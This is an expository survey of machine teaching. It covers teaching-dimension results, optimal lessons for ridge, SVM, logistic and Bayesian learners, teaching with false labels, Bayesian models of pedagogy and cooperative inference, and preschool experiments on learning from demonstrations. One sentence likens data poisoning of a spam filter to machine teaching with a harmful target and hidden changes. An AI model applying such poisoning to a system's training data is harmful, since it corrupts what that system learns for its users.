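Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose NCTD exceeds its VCD. Since the NCTD is never larger than the RTD, any such class would also have an RTD above its VCD. They checked the classes in the literature with an RTD above their VCD, including Warmuth's, and in every one the NCTD was at most the VCD.

Liu and Li's spring 2026 proof that the NCTD never exceeds the VCD in any finite class contains an error. For a class with VC dimension d, their procedure looks for labelings of d items that fit exactly one concept, uses each labeling as the lesson for its concept, removes those concepts and repeats. They claim in Lemma 2 that at least one such labeling always exists. If that were true, removing concepts in this order would also give a recursive teaching plan with d examples per concept, so the RTD could never exceed the VCD.

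Warmuth's class, with a VCD of 2 and an RTD of 3, shows that the lemma is false. Every labeling of two items fits two or three of its concepts, so the procedure can't remove even one concept. The proof fails where Liu and Li argue that a class must shatter d + 1 items if every labeling of d items fits at least two of its concepts. Their theorem holds for Warmuth's class, where the NCTD is 2, and may still be true for all finite classes, but that remains unproved.

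Other work in 2026 has made progress on special cases. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the closed neighborhood of a point is that point plus every point directly linked to it. *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) points out that any finite class can be represented by closed neighborhoods in some graph, so a solution for all graphs would answer the whole question. The paper proves that the NCTD is at most 5 for planar graphs, which can be drawn without any links crossing.

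In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (October 2026) lowered this to 2, the best possible, which confirmed that the NCTD is at most the VCD for these classes. They list as open whether this holds for all classes. Their proof starts from the fact that any five concepts have non-clashing lessons of one example each. If a point has at most four neighbors, at most five neighborhoods contain it, namely its own and those of its neighbors. The teacher begins each of their lessons by showing that the point belongs to the neighborhood, which rules out all the others, and adds one example to tell the remaining ones apart. The teacher then sets the point and its neighbors aside and repeats this with the rest of the graph. Graphs in which every point has at least five neighbors need a separate argument.

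There has been a larger advance on a related problem, sample compression. A compression scheme reduces a set of labeled examples to a few of them, from which a fixed procedure can recover all the other labels. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that for every class with VC dimension d, it is enough to keep on the order of d² log² d examples and a short string of extra bits. The best earlier bound that depended only on d was exponential. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344. It is still unknown whether a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

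The compressor and the procedure that recovers the labels share a convention, as a teacher and learner do. In Cai and colleagues' scheme, this convention includes a fixed ranking of the concepts, much as in preference-based teaching. But a teacher can choose examples from the whole domain and tailor the ranking to the concept class, whereas the compressor in this scheme can keep only examples from the sample it receives and has to work with any ranking.

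## Optimal examples for learners that fit a model to data

Most learning programs choose the hypothesis with the lowest total of error and penalty, rather than eliminating hypotheses. The penalty is usually on large weights, and a number λ, the regularization weight, sets its strength. The lesson therefore only has to give the target the lowest total, not rule out every other hypothesis.

### Two points for a boundary in any dimension

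Suppose a college accepts applicants whose two test marks add up to at least 100, and a teacher wants a support vector machine to learn this rule. The teacher picks any point on the boundary, such as marks of 45 and 55, and moves the same distance to each side, at right angles to the boundary. This gives a rejected applicant with marks of 40 and 50 and an accepted one with 50 and 60.

A support vector machine chooses the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. No line between two points can be farther from both than half the distance between them. Only the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them is that far from both, and here it is the target.

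Two examples are enough however many marks each applicant has. With 1,000 marks, the points equally far from two applicants still form a flat boundary. Zhu and colleagues point out that the VC dimension of such boundaries is 1,001, one more than the number of features. The lesson works because the learner prefers wide margins. A learner who only eliminated hypotheses would still have many candidates left, such as "accept if the second mark is at least 55", which also fits both applicants.

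### The teaching dimension of linear learners

A linear learner multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, sometimes with a constant. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out how many examples three such learners need when the teacher can construct any example. Ridge regression predicts a number, while the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression sort items into two classes. In the table, L is λ times the sum of the squared target weights, which are not all zero.

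| Learner | Exact weights, no offset | Exact weights and offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | does not apply | does not apply |
| SVM | L, rounded up | L, rounded up to an even number | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | L/0.2785, rounded up | L/0.2785, rounded up to an even number | 1 | 2 |

The even numbers are the sizes of the best lessons that Liu and Zhu found, which may contain one more example than necessary. The number of features does not appear in the table.

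Ridge regression without an offset needs only one example. The penalty sets all the weights to zero when there are no examples, and a single example can move them only along its own direction. The teacher therefore chooses an item that points in the direction of the target weights, then sets its label so that the weights move the right distance.

The two classifiers can need more examples because each example has a limited effect on them. In the fitted model, the examples' pull toward larger weights exactly balances the penalty's pull toward zero. The penalty's pull, measured along the target weights, is L. An SVM stops responding to an example once it classifies that example correctly by a fixed margin, so each example's pull is at most 1. For logistic regression, the maximum is about 0.28. If L is 9, the SVM needs nine examples and logistic regression needs 33, and in both cases they can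 all be copies of one item.

A teacher who cares only about the boundary can use fewer examples. Shrinking all the weights and the offset by the same factor doesn't move the boundary, so the teacher can aim for a version of the target with weights small enough to teach with one or two examples. Most of the 33 examples for logistic regression therefore teach the learner how confident to be and don't improve its ability to classify.

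### Teaching a learner with prior beliefs

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis and updates these probabilities after each example. For this learner, Zhu made the trade between accuracy and effort concrete by looking for the lesson D that solves

minimize −log p(target | D) + effort(D)

The first term falls as the learner's belief in the target rises. Searching through all possible lessons would be infeasible, but there is a shortcut for the exponential family, a group of standard distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. If the learner's prior has a matching form, the learner's final beliefs depend only on the number of examples and a few totals, known as sufficient statistics. For a normal distribution whose spread the learner already knows, the only total is the sum of the examples.

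Zhu's method first finds the ideal number of examples and the ideal totals. If the effort term is convex, allowing a fractional number of examples makes this a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. The method then rounds the number and looks for actual examples that produce the totals.

Suppose the fish in a lake average 30 cm, but the learner starts out believing that they average 20 cm and gives this belief as much weight as two examples. The ideal total length for a lesson of n fish is

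30n + 2 × (30 − 20)

With five fish, the lengths must total 170 cm, so the teacher should show fish that average 34 cm. The learner combines them with its prior and estimates (2 × 20 + 170)/7 = 30 cm. If the five fish had averaged the true 30 cm, its estimate would have been about 27 cm.

If each example adds a penalty of c, the ideal number of fish is 1/(2c) − 2, so five fish are best when c is 1/14. This number doesn't depend on how far the learner starts from the truth, but a learner who starts further away needs longer fish.

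Finding examples is easy here, since any five fish with a total length of 170 cm will do, including five of 34 cm each. It is harder if the learner also has to learn the spread, because the examples must have the right sum of squares as well as the right sum. For three examples with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5, the teacher could use 0, 1 and 2, or roughly 0.35, 0.5 and 2.15. Zhu's program starts with random examples from the target distribution and adjusts them until the totals match as closely as it can get them.

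The effort term can greatly change the lesson. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to learn how often three outcomes occur. Suppose the outcomes are birds on a lake, where 10% are herons, 30% are gulls and 60% are ducks. The learner starts out as if it had already seen six herons, three gulls and one duck. If examples require no effort, the teacher can outweigh this prior with data, and Zhu's program had reached 3,215 birds when it hit its computing limit. When each bird added 0.3 to the effort term, the program's lesson had ten birds.

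| Lesson | Herons, gulls, ducks | Loss plus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the program | 0, 2, 8 | 2.65 |
| Ten birds in the true proportions | 1, 3, 6 | 4.51 |
| Ten random birds, on average | varies | 4.97 |
| Lesson designed for free examples | 317, 965, 1,933 | 956.25 |

The best lesson contains no herons because the learner already expects far too many. The learner still ends up estimating 30% herons, 25% gulls and 45% ducks, which is far from the truth. The lesson is optimal by this measure only because the penalty for adding more birds would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

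### Choosing examples for a learner that moves in steps

When the learner uses gradient descent, the teacher has to choose each example to suit the learner's current weights. Let w be those weights, w* the target, and r the learning rate. The gradient g is the direction in which the learner's error on the example rises fastest, so the learner moves the opposite way, to w − rg. Its new squared distance from the target is

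‖w − rg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + r²‖g‖² − 2r (w − w*)·g

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and (w − w*)·g its usefulness. Difficulty is high when the learner's current answer is badly wrong, and a more difficult example causes a bigger step, whatever its direction. Usefulness measures how much of that step is toward the target. In each round, the teacher picks the example with the lowest value of r² × difficulty − 2r × usefulness.

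With a single weight, the calculation is short. Suppose the learner predicts wx for an item x, the true label is w*x, and the learner reduces half the squared error. The gradient is then x²(w − w*), so after one step

new error = (1 − r x²) × old error

If x² = 1/r, the factor is zero and the learner reaches the target in one step. Suppose the learning rate is 0.25, the learner's weight is 1 and the target is 3. The squared distance then starts at 4. All the labels in this table are true.

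| Item x | Label | r² × difficulty | 2r × usefulness | New weight | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 20.25 | 18 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

The item x = 3 is the most useful of the three, but it is so difficult that the learner overshoots and ends up farther from the target than it started.

If the ideal item isn't available because x can't be larger than 1, the teacher does best by repeating x = 1, which removes a quarter of the remaining error each time. Reducing the error from 2 to 0.001 then takes 27 examples, and each further decimal place takes about eight more. Liu and colleagues call this exponential teaching, because the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. They proved that it is possible for several standard learners with any number of weights, if the teacher can construct items that point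 along the learner's current error. But random examples also reduce the error exponentially in this simple case. With items spread evenly between −1 and 1, the learner would typically need about 84 examples, roughly three times as many as with the teacher.

The formula also gives a reason to start with easy examples. The difficulty term matters most when the learning rate is high or the learner is far from the target, because steps are then large and likely to overshoot. Near the target, usefulness matters more, and the teacher can use harder examples. When Liu and colleagues used this teacher to pick images of handwritten digits, it started with clear ones and gradually moved to ambiguous ones. In their tests on artificial data, the learner improved faster with the teacher's sequence than with the same examples in random order.

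Choosing the best example at each step doesn't guarantee the best lesson overall. A pool of n examples gives n^T sequences over T rounds, far too many to search, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that their teacher finds the best sequence.

They also compared the teacher's choices with video recorded from the viewpoint of an infant playing with toys. Both contained long runs of the same object. This resemblance is weak evidence that infants learn by anything like gradient descent, since an infant has other reasons to keep holding a toy.

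### When the best label is false

The optimal lesson for a learner may contain labels that are wrong. A ridge regression learner shrinks its weights toward zero, so true labels leave it short of the target. Suppose the target is y = 2x and λ is 1. If the teacher shows x = 1 with its true label of 2, the learner ends with a weight of 1. To produce a weight of 2, the teacher has to give the item a label of 4. In general, Zhu and colleagues show that the label should be

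w*x + λw*/x

The second term is the difference between the label the teacher gives and the true label, and the teacher can reduce it by choosing a larger x. At x = 10, a label of 20.2 brings the learner to exactly 2, while the true label of 20 brings it to 1.98. Ninety-nine copies of x = 1 with true labels would also bring it to 1.98, but no finite lesson with true labels can bring this learner to exactly 2.

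False labels can also speed up a gradient learner. The learner with a weight of 1, a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.25 moves only to 1.5 after training on x = 1 with the true label of 3. With a label of 9, it would reach the target in one step. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this idea. The teacher picks items at random and constructs only their labels, so it doesn't have to search for good items, and the error still shrinks exponentially.

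A teacher cannot reach some targets without using false labels. Suppose a logistic regression learner has a single weight of 2 and the target weight is 1. The learner already classifies everything correctly but is too confident. Every true label pushes the weight even higher, because more confidence in a right answer reduces the error. In the 2017 proof of exponential teaching for logistic regression, the teacher avoids this problem by labeling every constructed item negative, including items that the target would label positive.

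A false label doesn't hurt a program that keeps only its weights and discards the examples, but a person may remember the example. A student who is told that the answer for 1 is 4 may repeat it as a fact, or may look it up and stop trusting the teacher. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must use the target's own labels, from a lying one, and note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. There is also a practical problem, since the right size for the lie depends on λ, which nobody can look up for a person. For human students, it makes more sense to require true labels and accept a lesson that is longer or less exact.

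A teacher who must use true labels can still give a slanted lesson. All five 34 cm fish could be real, even though the selection is unrepresentative. These examples correct the learner's belief about the average length, but they could also convince a student that fish in this lake hardly vary. Zhu's learner avoids this mistake only because it treats the spread as known.

Data poisoning, such as the attack on a spam filter, has the same mathematical form as machine teaching, but the target is harmful and the objective penalizes noticeable changes to the data.

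### Teaching by demonstration

For skills that consist of a series of choices, such as finding a way across rough ground, the teacher can demonstrate the task instead of labeling items. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, which describes how much the demonstrator values each feature of a situation. Each choice implies that the chosen action was at least as good as the alternatives, which rules out some reward functions. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) had a program pick the demonstrations that most reduced the volume of reward functions still possible. It mostly picked starting points where two routes were almost equally good, since the choice between them shows how the demonstrator weighs distance against terrain. With random starting points, learners needed about 16 times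 as many demonstrations on two of the four tasks and 8 times as many on the others. But Brown and Niekum (2018) showed in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that volume can be misleading. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the volume drops to zero even though many reward functions may remain. Brown and Niekum instead treated choosing demonstrations as a set cover problem, in which the demonstrations must together imply every constraint implied by the demonstrator's full behavior. On random grids, their method used about 17 single-step demonstrations and left the learner choosing wrongly in 0.7% of positions, compared with 19% for the volume method, which stopped after about 8 demonstrations.

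A learner that sees demonstrations from only one environment can infer the wrong reward, because some trade-offs may never arise there. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that this ambiguity can remain even after unlimited feedback in a single environment. Their teacher first picks a small group of environments that together expose all the constraints available in the training environments, then chooses the feedback to give in each. They tested it on 50 grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, ten of which they kept out of the lessons. In those ten, the learner behaved as well as if it had known the true reward, after demonstrations in an average of four or five of the other grids. It did noticeably worse with the same amount of feedback spread at random. The best kind of feedback depended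 on the amount given. In one of their grids, five demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than five comparisons between pairs of routes, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down more.

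## Bayesian models of teaching and of learning from a teacher

The Bayesian learner who saw five 34 cm fish assumed they were a random catch, because Zhu excluded learners who expect to be taught.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modeled a learner who does expect it, and gave the teacher and the learner one rule each. Let d be the examples and h a hypothesis. The teacher's rule is

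Teacher(d | h) ∝ Learner(h | d)^α

The left side is the probability that a teacher whose target is h will show d. The right side contains the learner's belief in h after seeing d. The teacher therefore favors examples that leave the learner with a strong belief in the target, and α sets the strength of this preference. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples, at α = 1 it picks in direct proportion to the learner's belief, and at very high values it always shows the best example. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1. They point out that always showing the best example is risky if the teacher's model of the learner is slightly wrong.

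The learner's rule is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's habits as the source of the data:

Learner(h | d) = Teacher(d | h) × Prior(h) / total

The total is the sum of Teacher(d | h′) × Prior(h′) over every hypothesis h′. Each rule contains the other, so they have to be solved together. One way is to start with a literal learner, work out how a teacher would teach it, then work out what a learner who expects that teacher would conclude, and repeat these two steps with each new learner until the probabilities stop changing.

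### Two items worked by hand

Suppose a teacher teaches a new word by pointing at one animal. The word means either "dog" (h1) or "pet" (h2), and the learner considers both equally likely. The teacher can point at a dog (item a), which belongs to both concepts, or a cat (item b), which belongs only to h2.

A literal learner who sees the dog gives h1 ("dog") a probability of 1/2, and one who sees the cat is certain of h2 ("pet"). A teacher of "dog" can only show the dog, but a teacher of "pet" can show either animal. The literal learner would give "pet" a probability of 1/2 after seeing the dog and 1 after seeing the cat, so with α = 1 this teacher shows the dog one time in three. A learner who expects this and sees the dog gives "dog" a probability of 3/4, because the dog was certain to appear if the word means "dog" and had a 1/3 chance of appearing if it means "pet".

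| Round | Learner's belief in "dog" after seeing the dog | Chance that a teacher of "pet" shows the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 | (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5 |
| 3 | 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6 | (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 1/7 |
| 4 | 1 / (1 + 1/7) = 7/8 | (1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9 |

After k rounds the learner's belief is 1 − 1/(2k), so it approaches certainty slowly, reaching 99% after 50 rounds. Belief rises faster with a more selective teacher. With α = 2, it goes from 1/2 to 5/6 to 37/38.

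The learner's conclusion depends on how it thinks the example was chosen. If someone picked an animal at random and then said whether the word applied, the dog is no evidence either way, and the learner's belief in "dog" stays at 1/2. Shafto and colleagues call this weak sampling. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the animals that the word covers. The dog would then be picked every time if the word means "dog" and half the time if it means "pet", so the learner's belief in "dog" rises to 2/3. The teaching model was compared with both of these assumptions.

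### What people chose and what they inferred

In the first experiment, 18 students saw rectangles on a screen and clicked on two points to teach each rectangle to somebody else. A program marked each point as positive (inside the rectangle) or negative (outside it). The model predicts that two positive points will be in opposite corners and that negative points will be just outside the edges. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the positive points were in corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Of the negative points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

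Other students had to draw the rectangle from two labeled points. When they believed a teacher had picked the points, they drew rectangles with two positive points near the corners, or with negative points close to the edge. Students who picked the points themselves did neither. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that strong sampling also predicts a fairly tight rectangle around two positive points, which makes this comparison less decisive.

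Their second experiment separates the explanations better. They showed 28 people 27 cards with lines from 8 to 22 mm long, most of them of medium length, and asked for three cards that would teach someone the range of lengths. Random draws would mostly give three medium lines, but nearly half the participants picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Then 84 other people saw three cards each and judged whether new lines belonged to the same group. Some saw cards picked by a teacher and others saw random cards. The experimenters separately varied what they said about the source, so the cards themselves can't explain any effect of believing a teacher had picked them. People who believed this accepted a narrower range of new lines, since a teacher would have shown the extremes.

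The third experiment used three switches with hidden causal links. To teach a structure, 30 participants chose two switches to turn on, or one switch to turn on twice. Across the six possible choices, the model's predictions correlated with the participants' choices at 0.94 to 0.97. Suppose the learner sees the teacher turn on switch 1 twice, and all three switches come on each time. Either switch 1 drives both of the others, or the switches form a chain in which switch 1 drives switch 2 and switch 2 drives switch 3. Someone teaching the chain would have used the second turn to show what switch 2 does. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the switches leaned more toward switch 1 driving both of the others than learners who didn't.

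The model also fits some cases in which teachers avoid the boundary. When people in a 1997 study by Avrahami and colleagues taught categories whose items were hard to tell apart, they mostly picked clear examples. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this general pattern by giving the modeled learner imperfect perception. This supports the idea that people who teach a cutoff from easy to hard assume a fallible learner.

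Richer tasks reveal patterns that a single pair of points can't show. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) asked people to teach regular expressions, which are rules for matching strings of text, by giving examples of strings that match or don't. The examples came in clusters whose order mattered, and these clusters could make learning much easier. A learner who treats the examples as an unordered set would miss this structure.

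### Cooperative inference as rescaling a table

The same calculation can be written as a table with a row for each item and a column for each hypothesis. An entry is 1 if the item fits the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't.

| | "dog" | "pet" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the literal learner. Dividing each column of the result by its total gives the teacher. Dividing the rows again gives the learner who expects that teacher, and so on. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn iteration. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) used it in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* to study when mutual reasoning works, for equal priors and α = 1. They measure success by the cooperative index, the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher meant. In the dog example, the first learner and first teacher in the table of rounds would succeed 2/3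 of the time, and the index is 1 in the limit.

For tables with as many items as hypotheses, Yang and colleagues proved that the index is 1 exactly when there is only one way to pair every hypothesis with a different item that fits it. Here "dog" must be paired with the dog, so "pet" must be paired with the cat. Such a table can always be ordered so that the first item singles out one hypothesis, the next singles out one of those that remain, and so on. Recursive teaching works through a class in much the same order.

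Yang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes at least one such pairing. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that the procedure converges for a table of any shape, as long as no row or column is all zeros. The learner's and teacher's versions of the table may then converge to different values.

The two rules can have more than one solution, though. If both animals fitted both meanings, "the dog means h1 and the cat means h2" would satisfy the rules, and so would the reverse, but either solution would be collusion. Starting from what the items really fit avoids this problem, because the procedure then favors neither code and the probabilities stay at 1/2.

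### When the two parties hold different tables

No teacher and learner agree exactly on how well each example fits each idea, but Wang, Paranamana and Shafto showed that some disagreements don't affect the outcome. An entry affects it only if it belongs to a complete pairing. The entry for "a dog is a pet" doesn't belong to one, so the learner could give it a weight of 10 and still end up certain of "dog" after seeing the dog, though it would take more rounds.

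Changing a zero is more serious. Suppose the learner gives "a cat is a dog" a weight of 0.01. A second complete pairing now exists, and the learner's final belief in "dog" after seeing the dog falls from 1 to 10/11. A teacher who still has the original table would succeed with this learner about 91% of the time, or 99% if the weight were 0.0001. The loss disappears as the error shrinks, in line with a general continuity result that Wang, Paranamana and Shafto draw on. But it shrinks only roughly in proportion to the square root of the error, so a small error can cause a loss many times its size.

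Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extended the analysis to unequal priors and tested it by simulation. They altered 3% of the entries in 100-by-100 tables for one party. The changes impaired communication less when both parties reasoned to the limit than when they stopped after one step, which favors deep reasoning if people can do it.

They also raised every entry to a power λ before rescaling. A high λ makes both parties more decisive, as a high α does for the teacher, and so amplifies small disagreements between them as well as small agreements. Suppose two items, a and b, fit two hypotheses, h1 and h2, almost equally well. The teacher rates item a slightly better for h1, at 0.51 against 0.49 for item b, and the learner has these numbers reversed. With λ = 1, the learner is right about half the time, no better than guessing. With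 a very high λ, each party always follows its slight preference, so the learner is wrong every time. If their preferences had matched, it would have been right every time.

If the teacher and learner discover the difference, they can use a correction that Wang and colleagues derived to adjust the existing solution instead of starting again. In simulations, this correction worked very well for errors in the table but only modestly for errors in the priors.

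### Teaching dimension and the language of "some" and "all"

The Bayesian model measures how far each example moves the learner's belief, whereas teaching dimension counts the examples needed to rule out every other hypothesis. The Bayesian model can therefore also be used to evaluate a two-point lesson on a rectangle. Yang and colleagues describe machine teaching as one step of their procedure, with a teacher who always picks the best lesson and a learner who doesn't consider why the teacher chose it.

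They illustrate this with cutoffs of 1, 2 or 3. Every lesson must show 0 as negative and one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as positive. For a cutoff of 3, the teacher must show 3, which leaves a literal learner with all three candidates. Averaged over the cutoffs, this learner is right 61% of the time. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, mutual reasoning raises this to 100%, since a teacher with a cutoff of 1 would have shown 1.

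A learner with graded beliefs can also end up less certain than one that follows a strict convention. In the example of the three berries, of which at most one is poisonous, suppose the teacher can show only one. After seeing that berry 1 is harmless, a literal learner gives "none is poisonous" a probability of 1/3. With α = 1, mutual reasoning raises this to 5/11 in the next round, and further rounds never raise it above 1/2. A recursive learner would be certain of this hypothesis. The Bayesian learner stays unsure because its teacher shows a harmless berry a third of the time even when one is poisonous, since that example also leaves the learner with some belief in the target.

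The rational speech acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, applies similar reasoning to language. If a speaker looks at three apples and says that some are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because the speaker would have said "all". "Some" corresponds to the dog and "all" to the cat. These models usually stop after one or two rounds of reasoning and fit the speaker's decisiveness to the data, whereas the teaching model continues until nothing changes. Shafto and colleagues add that a teacher uses examples, which are inherently related to the concept, to convey something general, while a speaker typically uses conventional words to convey something specific.

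Wang and colleagues compared one round of reasoning with reasoning to the limit on data from the apple task, and both accounted for "some" implying "not all". For "two of the apples are red", reasoning to the limit gives exactly two, even if "two" literally means at least two, while one round gets the number right only half the time. People do read "two" as exactly two, but they may have learned that meaning, in which case the result is not evidence for either depth.

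### How deeply people reason

Shafto and colleagues say that their equations describe the outcome of the reasoning, and that people may reach it without recursion. One of their results gives some evidence for this. Learners who had first played the teacher showed all three predicted effects in the rectangle task and all four in the causal task, while learners who hadn't taught showed two in each. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have just taught remember what they would show for each concept, and can use that memory instead of working it out.

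The experiments can't determine the depth, because they compare the model with random choice. In the dog example, a learner who stops at 3/4 and one who goes on to certainty both favor "dog". *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) applies to language models a more demanding comparison that researchers first used on human teachers. The teacher picks a link in a network to reveal to a learner who has to find a rewarding route. Some models assume the teacher tracks what the learner already knows. Others assume the teacher doesn't represent the learner, and either follows surface features of the network or solves the puzzle and reveals the most valuable link.

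In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people taught short patterns of 0s and 1s by making a "necklace" that contained them. The Bayesian teaching model explained their necklaces better than a model that only favors simple ones. Still, people's necklaces were simpler than the Bayesian model's. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model favored 1000000101. Adding a complexity penalty to the model reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Perhaps people pictured a learner who finds complicated strings harder than the modeled learner does.

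Scale is another reason to doubt full recursion outside the laboratory. The rectangle model had to consider only 196 rectangles. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, note that analyses of recursive teaching have been limited to fairly small, finite sets of hypotheses and data. A student's possible misunderstandings of algebra are unlikely to form such a set.

### What teachers know about their learners

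The equations also assume that the teacher knows the learner's prior. Shafto and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiments made all hypotheses equally plausible. If the learner starts with a 10% belief that the word means "dog", and both parties know this, mutual reasoning after the dog appears raises that belief only to 20%. The learner already leans toward "pet", so a teacher of "pet" can safely show the dog, which makes the dog weaker evidence of the meaning the teacher has in mind. A teacher who wrongly assumes equal priors would expect the learner to become nearly certain that the word means "dog".

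In a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024), human teachers adapted their examples to what learners already believed. This skill develops in early childhood. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, 3-year-olds tend to assume that teaching another child a game means the child has learned it. At 4 and 5, children look at how the other child plays and can work out from mistakes what that child knows.

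Adults still make systematic errors. *Does the public know what researchers know?* reports that adults are biased against difficult conditions for children's learning, such as spreading practice out over time, even where these may help. Adults also tend to underestimate children's abilities, and one explanation in the paper is that they judge what they can observe directly, such as the words a child says, better than what they can't, such as how much the child can hold in memory. If so, a teacher's model is likely to be least accurate about the quantities that a lesson-planning program most needs, such as memory and learning speed.

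People are also imperfect judges of which examples help. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* used a model of the human learner to pick images that would help people predict an AI system's judgments, and the images did help. When people chose images themselves, they clearly preferred these to misleading ones, but only slightly preferred them to random ones.

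Feedback from the learner can help correct a teacher's model of the learner. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people take turns teaching a learner with a simulated teacher, whose lessons also changed the learner's beliefs. In one condition, the learner chose a statement to correct what the person had probably misjudged about the learner. Its final preferences were then closer to the target than when it said nothing or only summarized its beliefs. In the rounds taught by people, the correction worked better than saying nothing but no better than the summary. A summary of the learner's beliefs may therefore provide much of the benefit.

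Some recent models build this updating into the teacher, at more than one level. In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025), students belong to groups that may be unable to observe certain features, as a color-blind student can't use the color of a berry. For each group and feature, the teacher estimates how likely students are to perceive it. With no prior evidence, the estimate is 1/2, and it falls to 1/3 after one success and three failures. To choose a feature, the teacher draws a plausible value from each estimate and acts on those values, so it keeps trying features it is unsure about. It carries what it learns about a group from one concept to the next, while the students' beliefs are reset each time. The teacher's and students' decision rules stay fixed, so the teacher can learn what a group can see but not that the group learns differently from how the teacher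 assumes.

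## What learners infer from what a teacher shows and leaves out

A learner who expects a teacher to choose examples carefully can also draw conclusions from what the teacher didn't show. Suppose an adult hands a child an unfamiliar toy, says "this is how it works" and pulls a tube that squeaks. The child can reason as follows:

1. Someone who knows the toy and wants to help would show everything it does that matters.
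2. This adult showed only the squeak.
3. So the toy probably does nothing else worth finding.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the adult was to show more. Let q be the child's initial belief that the toy also has a light, and p the chance that the adult would have shown the light if there was one. After a lesson with no light, Bayes' rule gives

belief in a light = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q)

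If q is 1/2 and p is 0.9, the belief falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If the adult has just discovered the squeak and knows nothing else about the toy, p is 0 and the belief stays at 50%. If the phone rings halfway through the lesson and p is 0.45, the belief falls to 35%.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, used the Bayesian model of teaching to derive the premise that a helpful teacher shows every function of a toy. If the teacher stops early, the learner is left with more hypotheses than necessary and so gives each one, including the right one, a lower probability. Most parts of a toy do nothing, so the learner finds out more from seeing a part that works than from seeing one that doesn't.

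The premise fails if the teacher doesn't know the whole toy, has to stop early, or is teaching someone with different knowledge or interests. It also can't cover functions nobody has discovered yet.

### The toy with four functions

Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy that would make the child's conclusion false. Pulling a yellow tube made a squeak, but the toy also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a pair of tubes with mirrors inside that showed a reversed image of the child's face. They tested 85 preschoolers, aged 4 to 6, in a science museum.

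In the pedagogical condition, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, and pulled the tube twice. The interrupted condition was the same, except that she broke off right after the demonstration because she had forgotten to write something down. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again. In the baseline condition, she only looked at the toy with the child. In all four conditions, she then invited the child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

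| Condition | Children | Playing time | Kinds of action | Share of time on squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 25 | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 20 | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 20 | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 206 s | 6.2 | not compared | 1.15 |

The children who had been taught found fewer of the other functions, even though the experimenter explicitly encouraged them to explore. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so shorter playing time doesn't explain the whole difference. The interrupted condition is the most informative comparison, because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration, and the only difference was that the teacher seemed not to have finished.

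The result for playing time is weaker than the others. The statistical test compared the pedagogical group with the average of the other three groups, and children in the naive group played only 14 seconds longer than those in the pedagogical group.

A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether the adult has to teach the child directly. If children reason about why the teacher chose the demonstration, they should draw the same conclusion from a lesson given to someone who knows about as much as they do. Some children watched from about two meters away while the experimenter taught another child, and others watched her teach their own parent. In another condition, she made the toy squeak while saying to herself that she liked doing it.

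| What the child saw | Kinds of action | Share of time on squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for the child | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
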